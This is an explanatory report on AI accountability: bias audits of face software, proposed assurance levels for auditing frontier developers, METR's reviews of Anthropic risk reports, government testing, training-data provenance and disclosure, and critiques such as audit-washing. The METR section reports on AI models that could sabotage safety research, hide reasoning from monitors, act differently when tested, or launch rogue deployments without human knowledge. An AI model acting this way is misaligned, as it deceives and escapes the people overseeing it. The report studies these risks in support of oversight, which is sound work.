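| Company | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the original study had released improved products, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The two companies the study had not named performed worse than all three. This is some of the best evidence that a public audit can change what developers do, even when no law requires the audit and the companies haven't consented to it.

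This comparison is still not a controlled experiment. The original study did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The companies it did include knew what kind of test they had done badly on, and could have improved on those photographs more than on faces in general. But Microsoft and Face++ improved so much within about a year that it is hard to believe the publicity had no effect.

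Later work found that the problem extended beyond guessing gender. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), Patrick Grother and colleagues at the American standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many algorithms falsely matched people from some parts of the world between ten and a hundred times as often as people from others. The most accurate algorithms tended to show smaller differences. A company can respond to an audit by withdrawing a product instead of fixing it. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed gender.

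### Auditing a frontier developer

Gender Shades worked because anyone could buy the software and send it photographs. Outsiders cannot examine a frontier developer's unreleased models, its security or its decisions about risk in this way. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose giving auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information" to check these companies' safety claims and practices.

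They would have auditors cover four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a model permanently deleting important files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of customers' data.
- Harmful effects that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

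Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm. They deliberately leave broad economic and social changes off the list, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. An audit concerned with theft, weapons and large-scale accidents may also never examine the case of the rejected job applicant. Brundage and colleagues expect separate assessments of particular uses to deal with such matters.

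Their most distinctive proposal is to audit the whole company instead of a single model. They give four reasons why a correct finding about one model can mislead people about its developer:

- The developer may have riskier models that the auditor never saw, such as an internal research model with wider permissions than the public product.
- It may change a filter, a set of instructions or the tools a model can use after the audit.
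- Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
- The public product may be secure while the computers that store the model are easy to break into, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the product's safeguards.

Auditors would therefore examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing might mean the company has trained a model it has not disclosed.

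Few audits could cover all of this, so readers need to know how far to trust each one. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At higher levels, auditors see more information and rely less on unverified claims.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Auditors largely believe what the company tells them, and would miss hidden systems or deliberate concealment |
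| 2: moderate | Several months; partial access to the workings of key models, internal records, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent |
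| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

At the two lower levels of the scale, auditors can catch a company that has been careless or has fooled itself, but probably not one that deliberately deceives them. The highest level borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to check an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

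They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their summary describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Their detailed discussion calls Level 3 at least "very difficult" and Level 4 infeasible, and suggests that each might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They estimate that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. These are small sums for a leading developer. The obstacles to the top two levels are mainly technical, but developers would also have to be willing to give outsiders that much access.

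The scale may be most useful for making modest audits harder to oversell. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample Level 1 conclusion, in which auditors with three weeks of access report finding no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A company could easily restate that as "independent auditors found our system safe", which is a much stronger claim. A stated assurance level helps readers notice the difference.

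### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the first audits at Level 1. METR is an American non-profit that tests frontier models, and three of its staff contributed to the proposal. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's staff had argued that there was very little risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. A model with goals its developer never intended might, for instance, secretly spoil safety research or corrupt the data used to train its successors.

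METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an exchange of about two months. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier safety decision. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on.

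One of the assumptions was about the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading this text, which is useful only if training has not taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic need not have been dishonest in its first reply, but the belief was convenient, and an outsider's question led the company to check it.

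METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It mainly disputed the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that a model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, and might recognise a test, without writing either down. Anthropic's tests could then make it look better behaved than it was. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, three significant issues and nine minor ones remained.

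The review also shows the limits a Level 1 auditor has to accept. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it had completed only one interview by publication. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing used to develop the models. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication, though this did not change the text. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's public report to be reasonable, which is useful to readers who cannot see the redacted text.

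METR was more critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the newer Claude Opus 4.6. It again accepted that the risk was very low, but it was now "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available before release, when an audit could do the most good.

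In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk anyway. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged the evidence Anthropic presented inadequate to establish it. It reached the same verdict in its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), which took account of Anthropic's planned corrections. Such a finding is valuable because a company that is right for poor reasons may be wrong when it applies the same reasoning to a more capable model.

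METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) moved closer to auditing whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether these AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

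The companies had no right to approve this report, but they could redact information about themselves. They could also withdraw at any point before approving what METR could publish about them, without anyone being told. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering points that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It stands by its conclusions. The report's findings are easier to trust than any inference from its omissions.

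Outside review is not routine even at Anthropic. According to the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that helps govern the company could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but did not.

### Testing by governments

Governments also test frontier models, mostly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. Developers give it new models before release, and its staff look for ways to misuse them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues report that, before releasing their models, developers fixed problems that the institute and its American counterpart had found.

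This testing resembles one stage of an audit. The testers have expertise and no commercial interest in the result, and government staff may know things about weapons that no private auditor would. But a government can test whether a model helps plan a cyberattack without examining how the company makes decisions, and it may tell the public little about its findings.

Britain's AI Security Institute also cannot insist on seeing a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes as the Trump administration reversing its request. The institute does not seek stronger powers over developers. In its *Towards technical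 best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers its expertise for technical standards but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The American programme is voluntary too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has tested models before release. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the framework to an executive order of 2 June.

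The White House has since turned to private auditors as well. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a plan in September 2026 centred on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment remains voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract for an audit at Level 1 or below.

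### What an audit can establish

An auditor can establish that a claim was true of a particular system on a particular date. This is very useful when the claim is precise. An auditor can confirm or refute the claim that "the model gave the same score to 98% of test résumés after we changed only the name", and a developer that has made such a claim in writing can be held to it. A claim like "our model is fair" is hard to check because it doesn't specify what to measure.

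An audit's date matters because developers constantly change their systems. If a developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, earlier findings may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. Nobody has yet settled how large a change should require a new audit.

An audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies. Developers of frontier AI have no detailed, generally accepted criteria to meet, so an auditor may end up checking whether a company followed its own policy, and a company with a weak policy can pass. How much risk the public should accept is a political question that an auditor has no special authority to answer.

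Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors claim less. The gap could be wider for AI, because few readers know what the tests involve and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

An audit of the hiring model could show that it selects women at two-thirds the rate of men, and test résumés could show that the model itself causes the difference. The woman who ranked three hundredth still wouldn't know whether she would have got the job under a fair system, but the audit could give her evidence for a complaint if the report is public and names the tool the employer used.

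## The case for tracing training data

An audit can show that a hiring model scores women lower than men without showing why. The cause may be in the training data, such as past hiring decisions by a firm that rarely hired women. A developer that kept no record of whose decisions the model was trained on can adjust the scores but can only guess at the cause.

Advocates of data provenance argue that many other faults begin in the data. A person whose medical history turns up in a model's answers needs to know where the developer got it and who else has a copy. Auditors need to know whether a model trained on the questions in their tests, since it may score well by remembering the answers. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traces the sources of data used to train models on problems with checkable answers. It gives an example of a training question that nearly duplicates one in the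 MATH-500 mathematics test.

The origin of data can also decide a lawsuit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026). Two developers could train on the same book and face different claims because one bought it and the other downloaded it from a pirate library.

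Developers have to keep these records from the start. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that training is expensive and largely irreversible, so a developer that discovers a problem afterwards may have to train the model again. Not every fault begins in the data, however. For example, a list of sources would not have revealed that the order of two résumés can affect which one a model chooses.

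### What a provenance record holds

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for the changes made to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats lineage as one part of provenance, along with ownership, legal rights and trustworthiness. A useful record needs to cover all of these. The table gives invented entries for a dataset of past hiring decisions.

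| Field | Entry | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A logistics firm's recruitment software | Whose habits the model may have learned |
| Creator | Applicants wrote the résumés; 14 managers made the decisions | Who may have rights in the data |
| Licence | One vendor may use it until 2028 | Whether the vendor may pass it on |
| Consent | Applicants agreed to its use in recruitment | Whether training went beyond what they agreed to |
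| Collection date | 2015 to 2021 | Whether the decisions reflect an outdated job market |
| Changes | The vendor removed names and incomplete résumés | Whether people with career gaps disappeared from the data |
| Onward use | Versions 2 and 3 of the hiring model | Which models need repair if the data is faulty |

The record is more useful if it also includes the developer's decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging who approved a large training run and which data sources received exceptions to the usual rules. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that a summary of a dataset's contents hides the practices, standards and reasons behind the dataset. A court would learn more from an entry showing that a manager approved a dataset despite a lawyer's objection than from the dataset's name.

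### The main formats and who uses them

The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The people who made a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what others should use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Datasheets leave room for explanation, but they are hard to merge when a developer combines hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates "data provenance cards", which work like a bibliography. Developers can search the cards by licence or language, and join them when they combine datasets.

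In 2024, researchers and companies introduced Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. According to *Croissant* (2024), it extends Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web content, and has layers for general information, the underlying files, their structure and the meaning of the data. An extension covers responsible AI. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that search engines can find datasets described in this way and that common machine-learning software can load them directly. The format's supporters include Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. However, software cannot check whether a dataset's licence field was filled in correctly just by reading it.

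The Data and Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, designed its data provenance standards for businesses that exchange data. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists the eight subjects they cover: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. According to Cybersecurity Dive, IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart were among the 19 organisations that wrote the first version, published in July 2024.

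IBM tested the standards on its own data. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that IBM staff could review new datasets faster, but it gives no figures and acknowledges that other changes at the time also helped. IBM also recommended that the form ask which privacy tool the creator had used, instead of whether the data was anonymised, because laws define anonymisation differently and many people would not know the correct answer.

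The standards body OASIS is now turning the Alliance's work into a formal specification. It published a draft dated 7 May 2026 and took public comments until 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). The ballot in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026) lists only eight voting members, and the six who voted yes all came from Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data.

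Few developers document even the basics of their training data. Hugging Face's model descriptions have a place to list training datasets, but Jewitt and colleagues report that only 7.1% of models there have it filled in. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes the usual answer to questions about a model's data and licences as "a shrug with a bibliography". Some open projects do much more. The OLMo models come with detailed accounts of their data and how the developers filtered it. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source software projects, is working on a very small language model with complete provenance.

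### How a forum post loses its history

A record can fail even if nobody lies. In an invented example, a woman writes on a careers forum about returning to work after three years caring for her father.

1. In March 2024 a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, saves her post. In June the forum tells AI crawlers to stay away, and in August she deletes the post. Neither step affects the saved copy.
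2. A university team puts her post and 9,999 others into a dataset. It names the forum, but does not record when the crawler copied the posts or what their authors agreed to. It releases the dataset under a non-commercial licence, although the team owns only its own selection and labels.
3. A programmer adds the dataset to a larger collection, along with software for loading it. The programmer puts the software under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. The website hosting the collection shows "Apache 2.0" as the licence for everything in it.
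4. Someone else asks a language model to write four new versions of each post, mixes them with the originals and publishes all 50,000 without marking which are which.
5. The developer of the hiring model trains on the result. Its record reads: "50,000 careers posts, Apache 2.0, 2026".

A later reader would draw several wrong conclusions from that entry.

| What the reader would believe | What happened |
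|---|---|
| The developer had permission to use the posts commercially | The university team prohibited commercial use and had no power to license the posts anyway |
| The data reflects 50,000 people's experiences | A language model wrote four-fifths of it |
| People wrote the posts in 2026 | The original posts date from 2024 or earlier |
| Nobody had objected to the use of the posts | The forum had blocked AI crawlers and one author had deleted her post |

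If the woman asks the developer to remove her post, the developer will struggle to find it, let alone the four rewritten versions that may still mention her father's illness. An auditor might also conclude that the model learned from a wide range of careers, when most of the text repeats the same 10,000 stories.

The licence on a model or dataset may not reflect the terms of the data it contains or was trained on. *Don't Trust the Label* describes a popular language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has an Apache 2.0 label and is part of 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three require adapted versions to keep the original terms. A worse case is Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, which circulated under the permissive MIT licence.

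Data owners can also object too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a dataset of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl's archive of the web. Common Crawl obeys websites that refuse its crawler, yet the study found that about 353,000 sites in the dataset named the crawler in their access rules. The owners probably added those rules after Common Crawl had saved their pages.

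### What audits of datasets have found

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, showed how common such problems were. Mahari and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections, which developers use to adjust language models after their initial training. They gathered licence information from each dataset's paper and from websites including GitHub and Hugging Face, then looked for a licence that the creators had given the data itself, not just the accompanying software. They classified each licence by whether it restricted commercial use, required credit or required adapted versions to keep the same terms. When a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.

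GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The auditors reduced that share to about 30% by checking what the datasets' creators had written. This is encouraging because it means many of the missing records existed but had not been passed on with the data.

Where the websites did give a licence, it was often wrong. Hugging Face listed licences for 569 of the datasets, but 309 of these (54%) fell into a different category from the one the auditors assigned. In 175 of those cases the auditors had found no licence from the creators, so some of the mismatches may reflect permission that the auditors could not trace. More worryingly, of the 432 datasets that the auditors classed as restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122 as available for commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. The auditors say this is often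 because people mistook a software licence for a data licence.

The count of restricted datasets depends partly on the auditors' disputed choice to treat OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. The terms forbid customers to use output from OpenAI's models to build competing models, but they may not bind someone who only downloads text that another person generated.

In *Consent in Crisis*, the same group (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that supply text to three widely used training datasets. They used archived copies from 2016 to April 2024 to track changes in each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may copy.

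In the year to April 2024, the share of text from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Terms of service were stricter, restricting the use of 45% to 55% of the text in some way. A site's robots.txt and terms of service often conflicted, and many sites blocked some companies but not others. In the largest sources of one collection, sites representing 26% of the text blocked OpenAI, while sites representing 4% blocked Meta. To show whether a site objected, a record of training data therefore needs to include when the developer copied the page and which crawler it used, as well as the site's name.

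Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have since traced licences from datasets to the models and applications built from them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Even a correct permissive label may not be enough, because permissive licences require anyone who shares the work to include the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets did not include it.

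*Don't Trust the Label*, the group's study from July 2026, traces 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. "Share-alike" licences, which require adapted versions to keep the same terms, applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains but to the application in only 739, or 4.7%. Permissive licences remained in place in 95% of cases.

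These figures describe labels, and a changed label does not prove a breach of the law. Courts decide fair use case by case, and a developer with a good defence may not need the licence on its training data. The study also covers only models whose developers declare their datasets, and nobody knows whether the others are better or worse. Still, it suggests that clarifying the rights to a few datasets, such as ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, would help many people who use models built on them. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model built on unlicensed data acquired a definite licence.

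### Illegal images in an open dataset

The LAION-5B case is probably the best evidence that open data makes outside checks possible. LAION, a German non-profit, had published billions of captioned links to images on the web, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 another researcher tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory after seeing suspicious keywords in the public data, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel could investigate without LAION's permission or a contract.

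The observatory compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known child abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the researchers checked only a subset of the files, so the true number was probably higher.

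LAION took the dataset down and later republished it after removing thousands of links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. This did not affect models already trained on the images or copies of the dataset already downloaded. Publishing the links had also given anyone who downloaded the dataset a route to illegal material. Openness did not prevent the harm and may have added to it, but it allowed an outsider to discover the problem and LAION to remove the links.

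In 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child abuse material in data it had gathered for AI training. It removed them before training and reported them to the American clearing house for such material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). A developer can therefore check its data without publishing it, and Amazon caught the material at an earlier stage than LAION did. But child safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could prevent the police from finding the perpetrators and protecting the victims. Amazon said it had warned the clearing house in 2024 that it would not have enough information for investigators to act on, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

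Outsiders cannot repeat Amazon's search or tell whether other developers with closed data have searched as carefully. Recording each file's source and collection date could have given investigators a starting point, though it would not have kept the images out of the data.

### How much developers would have to disclose

"Transparency" about training data can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to a copy of every file. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of disclosure and ask which level each aim of transparency requires.

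| Level | What the developer provides | Aims it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | A description of the contents, sources and processing | Avoiding products that use personal data; seeing what the developer did to improve quality |
| 1b: supply-chain information | How it collected the data, and details of licences, consent, vendors and workers | Checking licensing; choosing products whose workers received fair pay |
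| 2a: membership access | A yes or no when someone asks whether a particular item is in the data | Finding one's own book or personal details; finding test questions |
| 2b: subset access | Part of the data | Judging whether the data represents the people it should, if the sample is random and large enough |
| 2c: full access | All the data for at least one part of training or testing | Judging representativeness in full |

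Shen and colleagues describe three ways disclosure laws can fail. One is the specification gap, a mismatch between a law's aims and its requirements. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs membership access (level 2a), which no current policy requires. California's AB 2013 and the EU's training-data summary both rely mainly on descriptions, and she would learn little from a statement that the data "may include copyrighted works".

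Disclosure rules are hard to enforce when nobody checks what companies disclose. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning, because advocates of AI transparency often cite them as a model. In 1994, the labels on 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later gave up on random sampling. AI disclosures are even harder to check, because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but no test of a finished model can reveal whether the people in its training data gave consent. Developers can also have a financial reason to hide their sources, since admitting to the use of certain books may invite a copyright claim far larger than the penalty for not disclosing them.

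Accurate disclosures can still change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Customers may not understand them, or have no alternative if every good model trains on most of the web. Companies may also respond in ways that defeat the purpose. After American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because listing it carried less risk than leaving it out. Similarly, a developer could state that its data may contain personal information, whether or not it had checked.

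Advocates of disclosure can accept much of this criticism. Shen and colleagues themselves want better disclosure laws, with a clear aim, a common format and an agency able to enforce them. They also recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and others who can interpret them for the public. Thiel's investigation supports this approach, since one specialist with access to the data was enough to prompt a correction.

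Advocates also point to people who cannot protect their interests without disclosure. The California Labor Federation supported AB 2013 because employers might use AI to judge workers and applicants, who could not otherwise learn what data those judgements relied on. In Britain, Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asks for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training, in enough detail for their creators to negotiate licences and payment. The government agreed in August 2026 that greater transparency can help rights holders, but promised only to look at best practice.

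Advocates have a stronger case for detailed records than for public summaries. A developer could keep a complete record, publish a short description and open the rest to courts, regulators and auditors under confidentiality rules. It could also answer questions about individual books without publishing its whole dataset. These measures would fill the specification gap for many aims and protect most trade secrets, although someone would still have to check the developer's answers.

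### Reading a record as evidence

A good record of training data is strong evidence against the developer that wrote it. If the developer of the hiring model recorded that a dataset was for non-commercial use and then used it in a commercial product, the developer cannot easily claim that it didn't know about the restriction. The record also lets the developer find every model trained on a faulty dataset and repair or withdraw those models.

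A record of training data is much weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else than that it used the items listed. Shen and colleagues explain that researchers can sometimes test whether a model trained on an item they already have, but it is very difficult to show that a record is complete when nobody knows what may be missing. A record can also accurately copy a false claim, such as the MIT license label on Books3.

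A model's output does not always reveal whether an item was in its training data. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed passages word for word even though the passages were not in the training data. The models had pieced them together from fragments. A writer who recognises her own sentences in a model's answer has good reason to ask for the training record, but she has not proved that the developer copied her book.

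The link between data and bias is uncertain too. A model trained on representative data can still be biased, and a developer can reduce the bias a model learns from unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight. If the record showed that the hiring model was trained on the decisions of a firm that seldom hired women, an auditor would have a plausible but unproven explanation for the low scores it gave women's résumés. To test that explanation, the developer could retrain the model without the firm's decisions and repeat the comparison of men's and women's résumés.

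## The case against relying on these tools

Only the developer could retrain the hiring model and repeat the comparison, and none of the laws described so far would make it do so. Some critics conclude that impact assessments, audits and provenance records are too weak to rely on, because all three depend on help from the company being examined. Others think the tools already require too much of developers, or require it too soon.

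### How a legal duty turns into office procedure

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst makes the first criticism most carefully in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He thinks assessments are worth having but expects companies to weaken them in practice.

He first argues that outsiders know too little about how developers design their models. The developer of a hiring model has to turn "good employee" into something a computer can predict, such as sales figures, years with the company or performance review scores. Each choice is defensible, but each selects a different mix of men and women. Regulators rarely learn which one a developer chose or what else it tried. Only the firm knows this, so only the firm can write the assessment. Legislators also lack these details, so they have to word the duty to carry out an assessment loosely.

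A firm can decide for itself what a loosely worded duty means. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to discrimination law. They created human resources offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. Managers talked about diversity more than discrimination, because diversity was easier to defend as good for business. Many of these measures did little for employees. Judges still came to accept them as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, so employers in effect helped to define what the law required.

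The same could happen to an impact assessment without anyone acting in bad faith. A developer might start by asking whether its model is fair to a woman who left work to care for her father. Its lawyers would ask how likely she is to sue, and its engineers would look for a number they could improve. The company might end up with a well-documented impact ratio above 0.8 without answering its original question. Selbst cites research that found a similar pattern at technology companies, where ethics staff were under pressure to treat ethics as protection against financial loss and to avoid anything that hurt profits.

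Courts may not restore an assessment law's original purpose. America's environmental assessment law declared ambitious goals, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the duties it creates are essentially procedural, so an agency that has properly studied the damage a project will do can still go ahead. Selbst expects American courts to treat an AI assessment law the same way unless it states concretely what companies must achieve.

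Selbst therefore separates two aims of impact assessment. The first is to make developers consider harm early, which he expects to work mainly in firms that already want to. The second is to produce information for future policy, which can succeed even if many firms comply only partly. The Knockri form is evidence for his second point, but only because Canada published it. Selbst is willing to consider confidential assessments, which regulators would summarise in public reports, because secretive companies would resist full publication. This compromise looks fragile, because a firm that words its assessment to avoid lawsuits may also mislead the regulator, and outsiders could not point this out without seeing the assessment.

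The best reply is that business reasoning sometimes helps. Selbst cites the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies take privacy more seriously when they make it part of their ordinary analysis of business risk. A study of American trucking found that companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to go beyond what environmental rules required, while competition left most others little room to do so. By analogy, a famous AI developer might write a thorough assessment while a small vendor of résumé software, competing for each contract, did the minimum.

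Selbst's remedy is to write minimum outcomes into the law, along with a list of the harms that every assessment must cover. Firms would have discretion only beyond those requirements. He accepts that the more a law relies on fixed standards, the more companies will aim only to meet them and treat the regulator as an opponent.

### Audit-washing

Critics use "audit-washing" to mean presenting a narrow audit as approval of a whole product. HireVue, an American company whose software scores recorded job interviews, faced this accusation in 2021. Some of its assessments had analysed candidates' faces, and in 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue then hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

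In January 2021 HireVue announced the audit's results together with its decision to drop facial analysis. The announcement gave the impression that the auditors had cleared HireVue's assessments of bias. The policy researcher Alex Engler, who read the audit, objected that it covered only one use of the software. It left out the facial analysis and the predictions of employees' performance, which had attracted most of the criticism.

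ORCAA's findings may have been right, but its audit covered only one use, while the public claim was about HireVue's products in general. An employer who read only the announcement could easily have bought a different HireVue assessment, believing that someone independent had checked it.

Defenders of audits can reply that Engler could expose the gap because he had the report. Without an audit, HireVue could have made the same claim and critics would have had nothing to compare it with. A sensible rule would require any company that advertises an audit to publish the audit's scope and conclusions in the auditor's own words. This would deal with misleading publicity, but a company could still choose to have only its safest product audited.

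### Whether stronger measures can do without them

Critics who find the tools too weak propose stronger measures, namely liability, inspection by regulators, licensing and prohibition. All of these add consequences, but it is less clear that they remove the need for assessments, audits and records.

Even if an employer shows that its hiring tool measures something the job requires, a woman it rejected can hold it liable for discrimination under American law by showing that it refused to use an available, less discriminatory method. To do so, she needs to know whether the developer tried predicting something else, what other training data it could have used, and why it rejected the alternatives. Selbst points out that an impact assessment would cover these questions, but that companies had no regulatory incentive to record the answers when he wrote. Courts may also hesitate to rule against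 an employer whose software is less biased than its old interviews.

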